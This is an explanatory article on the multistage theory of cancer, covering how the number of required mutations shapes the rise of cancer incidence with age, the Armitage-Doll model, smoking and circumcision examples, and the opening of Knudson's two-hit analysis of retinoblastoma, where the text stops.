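# Multistage carcinogenesis and how cancer risk scales with the number of cell divisions

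## What has to go wrong before a cell becomes a cancer?

Multistage carcinogenesis (carcinogenesis is the formation of cancer) is the theory that a normal cell becomes a cancer cell only after several changes have accumulated in one line of descent. Weiss (2004), in *Multistage carcinogenesis*, describes these changes as independent, sequential and stable, meaning that one does not cause another, they occur one after another, and a cell passes them on to its descendants. Epidemiologists reached this idea in the 1950s by studying how cancer varies with age, before molecular biologists could name the genes involved. Biologists call each change a hit, or sometimes a stage or step, and each one removes a barrier to cancer.

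*Cancer as a Microevolutionary Process*, a chapter in a standard cell-biology textbook (Alberts, Johnson and Lewis, 2002), defines cancer cells by two heritable properties. They multiply beyond the normal limits, and they invade territory that belongs to other cells. A tumour whose cells multiply but stay in one mass is benign, and a surgeon can usually cure it by removing it. Once the cells can invade, the tumour is a cancer, and its cells may travel through blood or lymph and start new tumours elsewhere.

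### Dividing cells and copying errors

A cell divides by copying its DNA and splitting in two, so that each daughter cell gets a full set. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical letter. The human genome is about three billion letters long, and most cells carry two versions of it, one from each parent. A gene is a stretch of DNA that, roughly speaking, specifies one protein.

In *The human cell count and size distribution*, Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023) added up about 1,200 groups of cells in 60 tissues. They estimated that a 70-kilogram man has about 36 trillion cells, a 60-kilogram woman 28 trillion and a ten-year-old child 17 trillion. Of the man's cells, 29 trillion are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus and do not divide, leaving about 7 trillion with a nucleus. These counts are uncertain, since studies of the same cell type commonly differ by a factor of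 two to four.

About 330 billion of these cells die and are replaced each day, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021), an account of a census by the biologists Ron Sender and Ron Milo. Each division adds one cell, so replacing them takes roughly 330 billion divisions a day, or just under 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) over 80 years. Alberts and colleagues also use 10¹⁶. *Number of cell divisions in an average human lifespan*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, gives the same figure and checks it with a different calculation. The body replaces its roughly 3 × 10¹³ red blood cells about 300 times in a century, which also takes about 10¹⁶ divisions. This agreement is slightly weaker support than it seems, because blood cells make up some 90% of the daily turnover and dominate both calculations.

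Copying errors add about one mutation, a lasting change in the DNA sequence, each time a cell divides. In *Measuring single cell divisions in human tissues from multi-region sequencing data*, Werner, Case and colleagues (2020) estimated this rate from 89 blood stem cells that other researchers had taken from a 59-year-old man. Cells that share a mutation normally inherited it from a common ancestor, so shared mutations reveal the cells' family tree. Because the number of new mutations per division varies around an average, the number separating two ancestral cells tends to be near a whole multiple of that average. The team used the spread of these numbers to estimate both the mutation rate and how often a line of cells died out. They found 1.14 new mutations per division in early blood development and 1.37 in the developing brain, based on neurons from one fetus.

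Other estimates differ somewhat. Yoshida's (2026) review, *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development*, gives 2.4 to 3.8 mutations for the first division of the fertilised egg and 0.7 to 1.2 for later divisions. A newer analysis of the same man's blood cells, *Measures of genetic diversification in somatic tissues at bulk and single-cell resolution*, estimates 4.3 per division, using a simplified assumption about how irregularly stem cells divide. One to a few mutations per division is a safe summary.

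Mutations can also arise from DNA damage, without copying. Pan, Maslov and Vijg (2026), in *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease*, distinguish damage from mutation. Damage is a chemical injury to DNA. One common type, the loss of a purine (one class of DNA letter), occurs about 10,000 times per cell per day. Enzymes repair nearly all damage. A mutation is an incorrect DNA sequence left by repair or copying, which enzymes can no longer recognise as an error. Cells that never divide can therefore still accumulate mutations. By Yoshida's figures, a neuron gains about 17 single-letter changes a year and a heart cell 19, compared with 14 to 17 for a blood stem cell, which does divide.

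It matters which cell a mutation strikes. The cells that line the gut last only a few days, so a mutation in one of them is usually lost when the cell is shed. The cells that can accumulate several mutations over decades are stem cells, which are long-lived, renew themselves and supply a tissue with new cells. There is good evidence that most cancers are clones, meaning that all their cells descend from one altered cell. In chronic myelogenous leukaemia, a blood cancer, pieces of chromosomes 9 and 22 have swapped places. Alberts and colleagues point out that the exact site of the break is identical in all of one patient's leukaemia cells but differs slightly between patients, as expected if each case began with a single accident in a single cell.

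### Brakes and accelerators

Most mutations give a cell no advantage in growth or survival. Those that do, and so help it towards cancer, are called driver mutations, and they occur mostly in two kinds of gene. The American Cancer Society's *Oncogenes, Tumor Suppressor Genes, and DNA Repair Genes* compares tumour suppressor genes to a car's brakes, because their proteins slow division or cause a faulty cell to die. It compares oncogenes to a jammed accelerator. In their healthy form, these genes help a cell grow when the body needs new cells, but a change can leave them permanently switched on.

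The number of hits needed depends on the type of gene. A change to one of a cell's two copies of a growth gene can have an effect. With a tumour suppressor gene, the healthy copy generally keeps working, so usually both copies have to fail.

Losing a DNA repair gene makes every later error more likely. Here too, one working copy can be enough. People with Lynch syndrome inherit one broken copy of a gene that corrects copying mistakes, and they have a high rate of bowel cancer. Yet Yoshida reports that their normal colon cells carry no more mutations than other people's, presumably because the second copy still works.

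A cell can acquire a hit through a change to a single DNA letter, but also by losing or duplicating a whole piece of chromosome, or by attaching chemical groups to the DNA that shut a gene down. It can pass all of these changes on to its daughter cells.

### Why one change cannot be enough

If a single mutation in the right gene were enough to turn a cell into a cancer, we would expect cancer to be far more common than it is. Alberts and colleagues put the mutation rate at about one in a million per gene per division. Newer sequencing work roughly agrees. Werner and colleagues' figure for blood is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per letter per division, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per division for a gene with 1,500 protein-coding letters. At one in a million, the 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime would mutate every gene about ten billion times somewhere in the body.

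Nearly all of those divisions happen in cells whose descendants soon die, such as the precursors of red blood cells. But even if only one division in a million takes place in a stem cell whose descendants will still be around decades later, that leaves 10¹⁰ divisions, in which each gene would mutate about 10,000 times. Even a single DNA letter whose change can lock a growth-promoting gene on would change about four times.

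Sequencing of healthy tissue has since shown that driver mutations are common in people without cancer, according to Yoshida's review. About 20% of normal skin cells carry a mutation in a gene called *NOTCH1*, and sensitive tests find expanded clones of blood cells in nearly everyone over 75. Only 0.5 to 1% of people with detectable blood clones develop a blood cancer each year. In the normal colon, about 1% of the lining carries a driver mutation. The lining consists of millions of tiny pits, each with its own stem cells, so this amounts to many thousands of mutated pits. *NOTCH1* is an imperfect example, because experiments in mice suggest that its mutation may hold cancer back in the oesophagus even as it helps normal cells to spread, but the blood and colon figures do not depend on it.

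Experiments on mice support this. When researchers engineer one cancer-related mutation into a mouse, it usually develops mildly abnormal tissue and occasionally a few benign tumours, but the vast majority of its cells carry the mutation without becoming cancerous.

### How often cancer occurs

Comparing such numbers with real cancer requires three measures. Incidence is the number of new cases per person per year, and mortality is the number of deaths per person per year. Statisticians usually quote both per 100,000 people, and both are most informative when calculated separately for each age. For all cancers together in the United States, the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Statistics* gives an incidence of 445.8 and a mortality of 145.4 per 100,000 people per year. Lifetime risk is the chance that a person gets a given cancer during their life. For a rare cancer, it roughly equals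 the sum of the incidence at every age the person lives through.

The American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026) puts the lifetime risk of any cancer at 39.2% for men and 38.7% for women. The risk of any one type is far lower, at about 4% for colorectal cancer, 1.6% for pancreatic cancer and around 0.5% for cancer of the brain and nervous system. Even for the most common types, breast cancer in women and prostate cancer in men, it is about 13%. About 24 in 25 people therefore never develop colorectal cancer, although each of them has probably had thousands of colon stem cells with a driver mutation.

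A new screening test can raise incidence without raising mortality by finding tumours that would never have caused trouble, and better treatment can lower mortality without changing incidence. Death rates are therefore a reasonable substitute for incidence only where a cancer kills most of the people who get it. This is true of pancreatic cancer, which 1.6% of Americans develop and 1.3% die of, but not of prostate cancer, which 12.9% of men develop and 2.2% die of.

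### Reading a power law off a plot

Cancer incidence climbs steeply with age, and this is the most important evidence for how many mutations a cancer requires. In the US, 88% of people diagnosed with cancer are 50 or older, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026). If one mutation were enough, and were equally likely to happen every year, a 70-year-old would be no more likely to develop cancer in the coming year than a 20-year-old.

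To say how steep the climb is, epidemiologists often try a power law, in which incidence *I* at age *t* is

*I* = *k* × *tⁿ*

where *k* is a constant that sets the overall level and *n* is the power. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log *I* = log *k* + *n* × log *t*

which is the equation of a straight line. If both axes of a plot are logarithmic, so that each equal step along an axis is a multiplication by the same factor, a power law becomes a straight line and its slope is *n*. This is the log-log slope.

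Suppose a cancer has an incidence of 1 per 100,000 at age 20, 8 at age 40 and 64 at age 80. Each time age doubles, incidence rises eightfold. The base-10 logarithm of age therefore increases by about 0.30 and that of incidence by about 0.90. Dividing 0.90 by 0.30 gives a slope of 3 on a log-log plot, so incidence rises with the third power of age. Under the one-mutation theory, incidence would be the same at every age and the slope would be zero.

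On a log-log plot, exponential growth, in which each extra year multiplies the incidence by a fixed factor, appears as a line that bends upwards. People often call any steep rise exponential, and the plot offers a way to check. The check is weak, though, because the ages from 25 to 75 span only a factor of three, and many curves look nearly straight over so short a range.

### Multiplying small chances

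Two events are independent if one happening does not change the chance of the other. The chance that both happen is then the product of their separate chances. A die shows a six one time in 6, so two dice both show sixes one time in 36. If the dice were glued together so that they always matched, the chance would be one in 6.

An expected number is the average count of an event over many trials, calculated by multiplying the chance in each trial by the number of trials. The chance of a double six with two fair dice is 1 in 36, so 3,600 throws should give about 100.

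This can resolve the puzzle when applied to cells. For example, a line of stem cells might divide 1,000 times in a lifetime. That is reasonable for blood, where the newer analysis of the 59-year-old's cells gave 10.6 divisions a year, or about 850 in 80 years. At one in a million per division, the chance that a given gene has mutated by the end is about one in 1,000. The example tissue contains 100 million such lines (a round number, for illustration), and cancer needs one, two, three or four independent mutations of this kind in the same line.

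| Hits needed | Chance for one line | Expected number of lines with all hits | Chance of at least one such line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | practically certain |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 0.0001 | about 1 in 10,000 |

Each additional hit required cuts the expected number a thousandfold. The risk in the last column is 1 − e⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the expected number and e is about 2.718. When *m* is small, this is almost exactly *m*, so an expected number of 0.1 means a risk of just under 10%. With these made-up inputs, requiring three hits brings the risk down from near certainty to the range of real lifetime risks.

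The multiplication in the second column is valid only if the hits are independent, and that condition is easily broken. Some people inherit a fault in one of the enzymes that copy DNA, and Yoshida reports that the cells of their gut lining carry about seven times the usual number of mutations. Suppose that one line in a hundred had such a fault from early on, and that each hit came seven times as often in those lines. The average chance of a single hit would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.06 in 1,000, and multiplying three such averages would give 1.2 lines in a billion with all three hits. But the faulty lines would get all three hits 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 times as often, so the true figure would be 4.4 in a billion, nearly four times as high. The multiplication also gives too low a figure when the first hit makes its cell multiply, because many more cells can then get the next hit.

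## Why do cancer deaths rise with about the sixth power of age?

If cancer requires several independent hits, their small probabilities multiply, which keeps cancer rare and also determines how steeply its rate rises with age. Researchers measured this rise before they could explain it. J. C. Fisher and J. H. Hollomon (1951) plotted American death rates from stomach cancer in women. Nordling (1953), in *A New Theory on the Cancer-inducing Mechanism*, plotted death rates from all cancers combined in men in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Norway. Using logarithmic scales for age and death rate, both studies found a nearly straight line with a slope of about 6 between the ages of 25 and 74. Each doubling of age therefore multiplied the death rate by about 2⁶, or 64.

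### Two explanations for one line

One prominent theory at the time held that a single mutation made a cell cancerous and that the tumour then stayed hidden for years. To produce the observed age curve for most cancers, this delay would have to average 70 years or more, which Nordling thought implausibly long. With a shorter delay, one mutation would make cancer about equally common at every age once the delay had passed. K. H. Bauer, who defended the theory, had estimated average delays of 9 years for cancers caused by X-rays and 40 years for those caused by sunlight in sailors.

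Nordling proposed that cancer requires more mutations rather than a longer wait. If a cell needs two, the number of cells that already have one grows in proportion to age, so the rate at which cells get their second does too. With three mutations the rate rises with the square of age, and with four, the cube. A sixth-power rise suggests seven mutations. H. J. Muller (1951) and Stocks (1953) also independently suggested several successive mutations. *A Study of the Age Curve for Cancer of the Stomach*, Stocks's paper, followed groups of people born in the same years.

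Fisher and Hollomon instead supposed that a single cancer cell cannot sustain its own growth, and that a tumour starts only when six or seven cancer cells form a colony. If each cell's chance of having turned cancerous grows in proportion to age, the chance that six or seven neighbouring cells have all turned cancerous grows with a high power of age, which gives an equally steep curve.

In *The Age Distribution of Cancer and a Multi-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (1954), Peter Armitage and Richard Doll, of the Medical Research Council's statistical unit in London, pointed out that the colony hypothesis also predicts how risk depends on the dose of a carcinogen (an agent that causes cancer). A carcinogen would raise the chance for every cell in the colony, so risk should rise with the fifth or sixth power of the dose, and doubling the dose would multiply the number of tumours by 32 or 64.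 In experiments, doubling the dose generally just doubled the number of tumours. Armitage and Doll concluded that the colony hypothesis, at least in its simple form, was untenable.

Nordling's theory would have the same problem if one carcinogen sped up all seven mutations, since doubling the dose would then multiply the risk by 2⁷, or 128. Armitage and Doll avoided this by supposing that different agents cause different mutations, so that any one carcinogen speeds up only one of them. This assumption is reasonable for seven different changes in one cell but much harder to justify for the same change in seven neighbouring cells, so the dose evidence counts against the colony idea but not against Nordling's theory. However, three years later Armitage and Doll acknowledged that tumours do not always increase in proportion to dose, particularly when the cancer is common, and called proportionality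 at low doses a working hypothesis.

### Which cancers follow the line

The 1954 paper also tested the sixth power on one cancer at a time. Its data were the death rates for England and Wales in 1950 and 1951, in five-year age groups from 25 to 74, for every cancer that killed more than 1,000 people of one sex in each year. That gave 17 combinations of cancer and sex. Nine of them lay fairly close to a line of slope 6, and these are the slopes that Armitage and Doll calculated for them:

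| Cancer | Slope, men | Slope, women |
|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | 6.26 | too few deaths |
| Stomach | 5.91 | 5.27 |
| Colon | 5.18 | 4.97 |
| Rectum | 5.62 | 5.03 |
| Pancreas | 5.76 | 6.48 |

The slopes average 5.6. Their range is wider than it looks, because doubling a person's age multiplies the death rate by 31 at a slope of 4.97 and by 89 at a slope of 6.48. The lower slopes come partly from unexpectedly high death rates among the young. Armitage and Doll suggested that a small group of people might be especially susceptible early in life. People with polyposis coli, an inherited condition that causes growths in the bowel, were already known to be such a group for cancers of the colon and rectum.

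The other eight followed the line only in part or not at all. These were cancers of the lung, bladder and prostate in men, and of the lung, breast, ovary, cervix and body of the womb in women. For each there was already some reason to think the causes varied over a person's life or from one generation to the next. Hormones influence the prostate, breast, ovary and womb. Smoking had become more common over the previous 50 years, and some men had been exposed to bladder carcinogens at work at various ages.

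Explaining away the cancers that don't fit makes the theory hard to refute, but for lung cancer the explanation could be tested. Old people in 1950 had lower lung cancer rates than the sixth power predicts, and Armitage and Doll attributed this to their generations having smoked less. If so, the shortfall should disappear in data that follow people born in the same five-year period as they age, and it did.

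Later work on stomach cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no known link with hormones, supported the straight line. *The two "hit" and multiple "hit" theories of carcinogenesis* (Ashley, 1969) used 36,236 deaths among women in England and Wales from 1958 to 1963 and found a slope of 5.83, with the line fitting extremely well between the ages of 35 and 80. *Susceptibility to stomach cancer* (Hems, 1968) examined seven countries and found that one straight line fit men's rates through most of adult life, but women's rates needed two.

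### From hits to a power of age

Armitage and Doll showed mathematically how the power arises. In their model, each of *N* lines of cells (a line is a cell and its descendants) becomes cancerous after *k* hits, which must occur in a fixed order. The chance per year of the first hit in a line is *u₁*, the chance per year of the second in a line that already has the first is *u₂*, and so on. These chances are small and constant throughout life, and hits are permanent.

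The chance that a line has a particular hit by age *t* is close to *u* × *t*. For instance, a hit with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year has a chance of about 5% by age 50. (The exact value is 1 − e⁻ᵘᵗ, or 4.9%.)

Next, consider the first *k* − 1 hits and ignore their order for the moment. Because they are independent, the chance that a line has all of them by age *t* is the product

*u₁* × *u₂* × … × *uₖ₋₁* × *tᵏ⁻¹*

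The power of age enters here. Each hit that must already have happened contributes one factor of *t*.

However, only one order counts. A set of *k* − 1 hits can occur in (*k* − 1)! orders, where (*k* − 1)! is all the whole numbers from 1 to *k* − 1 multiplied together. Each hit is equally likely to happen at any moment up to age *t*, so all the orders are equally likely. The product must therefore be divided by (*k* − 1)!, which is 720 when *k* is 7.

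A line that has *k* − 1 hits gets the final one with chance *uₖ* in the coming year. Multiplying by that chance, and by the number of lines, gives the incidence:

*I* ≈ *N* × *u₁* × *u₂* × … × *uₖ* × *tᵏ⁻¹* / (*k* − 1)!

Everything in the formula except *t* is constant, so on a log-log plot it is a straight line with a slope of *k* − 1. The final hit adds no power of age because it has to happen at age *t*, not at some earlier time. With seven hits, incidence rises with *t⁶*, so it is 64 times as high at 80 as at 40, and about 4,100 times as high at 80 as at 20.

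The slope reflects only rate-limiting steps, which are hits slow enough to determine when cancer appears. A hit so fast that nearly every cell lineage has it by age 25 does not make the later rise in deaths steeper. Later researchers disputed whether the slope is a reliable count of even the slow hits.

The slope would still be 6 if the seven hits could come in any order. The division by 720 would disappear, and any of the seven could be the last, which multiplies the result by 7. Incidence would therefore be 5,040 times as high for the same hit rates. In some cases the order may be partly fixed. *Cancer and ageing in mice and men* (1975) says that animal experiments make some ordering probable but that not every stage must have a fixed place. It also allows the rate of one hit to depend on which hits came before, as when an early hit damages DNA repair.

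The derivation does not require the hits to be mutations. Armitage and Doll required only that each change be specific, discrete and stable, and they noted that carcinogens do not always cause mutations. Doll later told Weiss that this caution was deliberate. In the animal experiments of the time, researchers first applied a chemical that caused mutations and then one that caused inflammation without mutations, and both contributed to the tumours.

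### The hit rate the formula needs

The formula also fixes how fast the hits must come, and here it runs into difficulty. Suppose a tissue has 100 million lines of cells, cancer needs seven hits at equal rates, and incidence at age 70 is 1 in 1,000 per year. Then

10⁻³ = 10⁸ × *u⁷* × 70⁶ / 720

Since 70⁶ is about 1.18 × 10¹¹, *u⁷* is about 6.1 × 10⁻²⁰, and *u* is about 1.8 × 10⁻³. Each line would need about a 1 in 550 chance per year of getting each hit.

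Measured mutation rates are far lower. According to Yoshida's 2026 review, a blood stem cell gains 14 to 17 single-letter changes a year. Its genome has about six billion letters, so one copy of a gene with 1,500 protein-coding letters gains about 4 × 10⁻⁶ changes a year, a rate about 450 times too low. Most of those changes would not disable the gene, which widens the gap. The gap narrows to the extent that cells can also lose whole pieces of chromosome, or that damage to any of several genes counts as the same hit.

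A wrong guess about the number of cells cannot close the gap, because the calculation takes a seventh root. Making the tissue 100 times larger lowers the required rate only by a factor of 1.9. Allowing the hits to come in any order lowers it by a factor of 3.4, to about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. At a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year, seven hits would make the cancer more than 10¹⁸ times rarer than it is, so rare that nobody would ever have had it.

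In 1969, Ashley calculated a rate of about 1 × 10⁻³ per hit, assuming a billion stomach cells and 120 deaths per million women at age 50. (He divided by 5! where the formula has 6!, and correcting this gives 1.3 × 10⁻³.) His figure was 50 to 60 times the spontaneous mutation rate per gene then in use, and he thought carcinogens in contact with the stomach lining might account for the difference. The mismatch with modern measurements is harder to explain by carcinogens. Another possible explanation is that partly altered cells multiply, so that later hits have many more targets. Fisher proposed this in 1958, and *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* (Armitage and Doll, 1957) had already used growing clones to get a similar curve from only two hits.

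### Early hits matter early, late hits matter late

The derivation assumes that hit rates stay constant, but they can change when people start or stop smoking, change jobs or go through menopause. Armitage and Doll worked out that when the rate of just one hit varies with age, the effect depends on where that hit comes in the sequence.

Suppose cancer needs seven hits and appears at age *t*, and ask when hit number *s* occurred. If it occurred at age *a*, then *s* − 1 hits had to fit into the years before *a*, which contributes a factor of *a* to the power *s* − 1. Another 6 − *s* hits had to fit between *a* and *t*, before the seventh arrived at *t* itself. The importance of the hit rate at age *a* is therefore proportional to

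*a*ˢ⁻¹ × (*t* − *a*)⁶⁻ˢ

For the first hit this is (*t* − *a*)⁵, which is largest at birth and shrinks quickly. For the second it peaks a fifth of the way through the period, for the third two-fifths of the way, and for the sixth at the end. For the seventh, only the rate at the moment of observation matters. The table shows how incidence at age 60 changes if something doubles the rate of one hit for ten years and then stops.

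| Hit that speeds up | Extra incidence at 60 if it doubles from birth to 10 | Extra incidence at 60 if it doubles from 40 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67% | 0.1% |
| Third | 6% | 9% |
| Sixth | 0.002% | 25% |
| Seventh | none | none |

An early hit in childhood leaves decades for the remaining hits to occur, whereas a sixth hit at that age has almost no effect because hardly any cells have the other five yet.

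Armitage and Doll tried the rule on cancer of the penis. Circumcision on the eighth day of life was known to give complete protection, but circumcision at about 14 did not. They supposed that the first of seven hits happens only where there is a foreskin. Circumcision at age *a* then stops all further first hits, and adding up the importance of the years before *a* gives a simple result. Compared with an uncircumcised man, the risk at age *t* is

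1 − ((*t* − *a*) / *t*)⁶

The patients were 53 years old on average. By that age, a man circumcised at 11.5 has lived 41.5/53, or 0.78, of his life since circumcision. The sixth power of 0.78 is 0.23, so his predicted risk is 1 − 0.23, or 77%, of an uncircumcised man's. The three circumcised groups compare as follows.

| Age at circumcision | Men with the cancer | Men with other tumours | Observed relative risk | Predicted relative risk |
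|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0 | 18 | 0.00 | 0.30, or about 0.01 if done in the first weeks |
| 6–16 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 17–35 | 5 | 7 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Never | 93 | 125 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agreement is close, but the paper warned that with so few men it "must be largely coincidental". The data also cannot establish which hit is involved. If the foreskin affected the second hit instead of the first, the predicted risks for the two older groups would be 0.39 and 0.89. With this many controls, about one patient would be expected in the 6–16 group and between four and five in the 17–35 group, compared with the two and five observed. The data do support the general pattern that removing a cause early prevents the cancer and removing it later does much less.

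Industrial bladder cancer gave a similar hint. R. A. M. Case had told Armitage and Doll that among men who developed it, the average time from starting the job to the tumour did not depend on how long they had been exposed. That would make sense if the chemical caused the first hit, because the earliest years of exposure would then matter most. The timing rule could also explain why death rates from cervical cancer stopped rising after about age 60. If whatever causes the sixth hit disappeared in middle age, the number of lines with six hits would stay fixed, and they would keep getting the seventh at a steady rate.

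### What happens after a smoker stops

Smoking gives a better test because millions of people have started and stopped at known ages. *Bladder cancer mortality of workers exposed to aromatic amines* cites a 1978 study by Doll and Richard Peto, in which lung cancer incidence depended on a power of the number of years smoked, regardless of starting age. Yasui and Liu (2025), in *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, say that incidence rises with the fourth power of years smoked and stays roughly constant after smoking stops.

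A fourth power corresponds to five hits, and the timing rule narrows down which of them smoke affects. One example is someone who smokes from age 20 to 50.

The extra lung cancer incidence from smoking levels off when a smoker quits. If smoke sped up only the first of the five hits, the extra incidence would keep climbing, because cell lines with that hit would go on collecting the others. In someone who smoked from 20 to 50, it would be about 7.5 times as high at 70 as at 50. If smoke sped up only the fifth and last hit, the extra incidence would vanish at once on quitting. If smoke sped up only the fourth hit, the extra incidence would level off, but a person who smoked from 30 to 60 would have twice the extra incidence of one who smoked from 20 to 50, because the older smoker's cells would have had more time to collect the earlier hits. That contradicts the finding that the extra incidence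 depends only on how long a person smoked.

The combination that fits the data is for smoke to speed up both the first hit and the fourth. Most of the extra cancers then come from cell lineages that got both hits from smoking, so the extra incidence grows with the fourth power of the duration of smoking and stays level after a smoker stops. Stopping is therefore very worthwhile, even though the excess never disappears. At 70, someone who smoked from 20 to 50 would have about 13% of the extra incidence of someone who had smoked since 20 without stopping, since 30⁴ is about 13% of 50⁴.

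The multistage model does not fit all the data. *Multistage models for carcinogenesis* (1989), a review that compared the theory with several human and animal data sets, found that lung cancer risk in ex-smokers fell quite differently from the model's prediction. Because a cell line never loses its hits, the model can produce a plateau or a sudden drop in risk, but not a gradual decline. If risk does fall slowly after smoking stops, altered cells must be dying out or being displaced by their neighbours, which the model does not include. The review concluded that the multistage formula often fits cancer data but does not necessarily describe the underlying biology. In contrast, Armitage (1985) judged in *Multistage models of carcinogenesis* that the simple model explained both the power law and the effects of changing exposure.

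### The doubts of 1954

Armitage and Doll did not claim to have proved that cancer takes seven stages, and wrote that fewer would be enough if the rate of at least one change rose with age. For example, if one change occurred at a rate proportional to the square of age, five changes would be enough to produce a sixth-power curve. They also used deaths in place of new cases, and their figures for young people were imprecise. For stomach cancer in women, the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, was 18% of the death rate at ages 25 to 29 but 2% at 70 to 74.

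Their broadest worry was that the pattern might have nothing to do with hits. Strokes caused by bleeding, coronary thrombosis and stomach ulcers also become more common with age in a similar way, and they found it hard to believe that all these diseases shared a mechanism. Nordling, by contrast, had thought the sixth power was characteristic of cancer. Later that year, Iversen (1954) supported the doubts about hits in *Human Cancer and Age*, showing that deaths from diabetes, allergic disorders and pernicious anaemia also fall on straight lines. Researchers have since applied the same formula to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. *The multistep pathogenic hypothesis of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (2026) concludes that the formula is incompatible with the data on that disease.

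Iversen also offered a rival model with one hit, in which the number of cells that a carcinogen can affect grows along an S-shaped curve. Such curves have nearly straight stretches when plotted on logarithmic scales, and he obtained slopes of 3, 4.5 and 6 by changing the speed of growth. But for incidence to rise 64-fold between ages 40 and 80, the number of susceptible cells would also have to rise 64-fold, in organs that finished growing long before, and Iversen had no measurements showing that it does. He was still right that a straight line of slope 6 can come from something other than seven hits.

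### Very old age

Cancer rates do not keep rising with age indefinitely, as a power law would. Nordling knew that the recorded cancer death rate fell after about 70 in several countries, and he accepted that if cancer really stopped increasing at some age, "the hypothesis must be rejected". He thought the fall came from errors in the records. It appeared in countries where doctors attributed many deaths to senility or unknown causes, and he could restore the expected curve by counting about a quarter of those deaths as cancer. Countries with detailed statistics, such as the United States and Britain, showed no fall.

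Better data have since shown that the curve does bend. In Ashley's figures, the death rate from stomach cancer was 1,142 per million for women aged 70 to 74. His slope of 5.83 would predict about 2,400 at 80 to 84 and 3,400 at around 87, but the recorded rates were 2,225 at 80 to 84 and 2,596 at 85 and over. He suspected that doctors investigated very old women less thoroughly. The change is larger in modern American data. *Profound synchrony of age-specific incidence rates and tumor suppression* (Richardson, Anghel and Deng, 2021) reports that adult cancer incidence generally peaks at around 80 and approaches zero after 100.

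The multistage model's predicted incidence eventually levels off, as Armitage and Doll noted in 1957, because the approximation *u* × *t* overstates the chance of a hit once that chance is no longer small. This effect is much too weak to explain the observed bend. With seven hits, each at a rate of 1.8 × 10⁻³ a year, the exact incidence is 12% below the formula's at age 70 and 15% below it at age 90, and the slope at 90 is still 5.8.

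Something else must change in old age, and there are several candidates. Richardson and colleagues multiply the power law by a factor of 1 − 0.0099 × *t*, which falls to zero at about age 101. With seven hits, the resulting curve peaks at about age 87. They suggest that aging tissue holds tumours back, for example because stem cells run out or growth hormones decline. But the factor is an empirical fit rather than a measurement of any such process. It already lowers the predicted incidence by more than two-thirds at age 70, so it changes the shape of the whole adult curve and the number of hits that fits best.

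Missed diagnoses probably contribute as well. In a Japanese study of 871 autopsies, which Richardson and colleagues describe, the ratio of cancers that doctors had not found during life to cancers that had spread was 0.64 in patients aged 48 to 84 and 1.4 in older patients. Old people therefore have many tumours that never enter the incidence figures, although some of these would never have caused illness.

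Another possibility is that only some people are susceptible, and that most of them have had the disease by 85. If 1% of a population were susceptible, an overall incidence of 1 in 1,000 a year would be 1 in 10 a year among susceptible people, and they would soon run out. Cook and colleagues used this assumption to fit a curve to stomach cancer in men. According to Richardson and colleagues, up to age 105 this curve fits about as well as the one with the old-age factor.

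If people differ this much, a population's curve may not describe any individual's risk. Yasui and Liu tested this with American records of 140,566 people who had had cancer in one kidney, 2,316 of whom later developed a new cancer in the other. If a person's risk followed a sixth-power law, it would rise about ninefold between 45 and 65. But the rate of new cancers in the second kidney stayed constant for a few decades after the first diagnosis, whatever the patient's age at that diagnosis. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in the second breast of women with breast cancer, and in the twins and other female relatives of such women.

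Yasui and Liu propose that each person's risk rises as a power of age and then levels off at an age that depends on inheritance and lifestyle. In their account, the population's curve keeps rising because people reach their plateaus at different times. The finding in patients who have already had one kidney cancer does not overturn the multistage model, because these patients are not typical and treatment may alter their later risk. But it means that a smooth sixth-power curve for millions of people could be a mixture of individual curves with quite different shapes.

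## How did a childhood eye cancer reveal two hits?

Several models can produce the same straight line on a log-log plot, so we cannot tell from the age curves of adult cancers how many hits a cancer needs. It helps to compare two groups of people who get the same cancer, one of which had a hit in every cell at birth. Retinoblastoma, a cancer of the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, allows this comparison. Cowell (1991), in *The genetics of retinoblastoma*, puts its frequency at about 1 in 20,000 young children.

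In *Mutation and Cancer* (1971), Alfred Knudson, a paediatrician and geneticist in Houston, studied 48 cases of retinoblastoma, a childhood eye cancer, together with published reports. He concluded that the cancer takes two mutations. In the inherited form, a child is born with one, and in the non-inherited form, both happen after conception.

### Why this tumour was a good choice

Knudson (2005), in *A Personal Sixty-Year Tour of Genetics and Medicine*, recalled how he arrived at the two-hit idea. Some cancers run in families as if caused by a single faulty gene, yet inheriting the gene clearly did not produce a tumour by itself. In adults, the tumour appears decades after birth, which leaves time for any number of further hits. But retinoblastoma can be present at birth, so it had to require few further hits, "possibly even just one".

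Children with retinoblastoma have tumours in one eye (unilateral disease) or both (bilateral disease). In a review lecture, *Hereditary cancers*, Knudson (1989) attributes about 40% of cases to a germline mutation, which comes from the egg or sperm and is therefore in every cell of the child. Virtually all children with bilateral disease have such a mutation, as do 10 to 15% of those with unilateral disease. The other 60% of cases are sporadic, meaning the child inherited no hit. Family history is a poor guide to whether a child has a germline mutation, because about 80% of these mutations are new and the parents are healthy. Each child of a carrier still has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation.

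### Three tumours per carrier

If every retinal cell in a carrier needs just one more rare hit, and each cell gets it or escapes it independently, the number of tumours should vary from carrier to carrier according to the Poisson distribution. This formula gives the chance of seeing *n* random events when the average is *m*:

*P*(*n*) = *mⁿ* × e⁻ᵐ / *n*!

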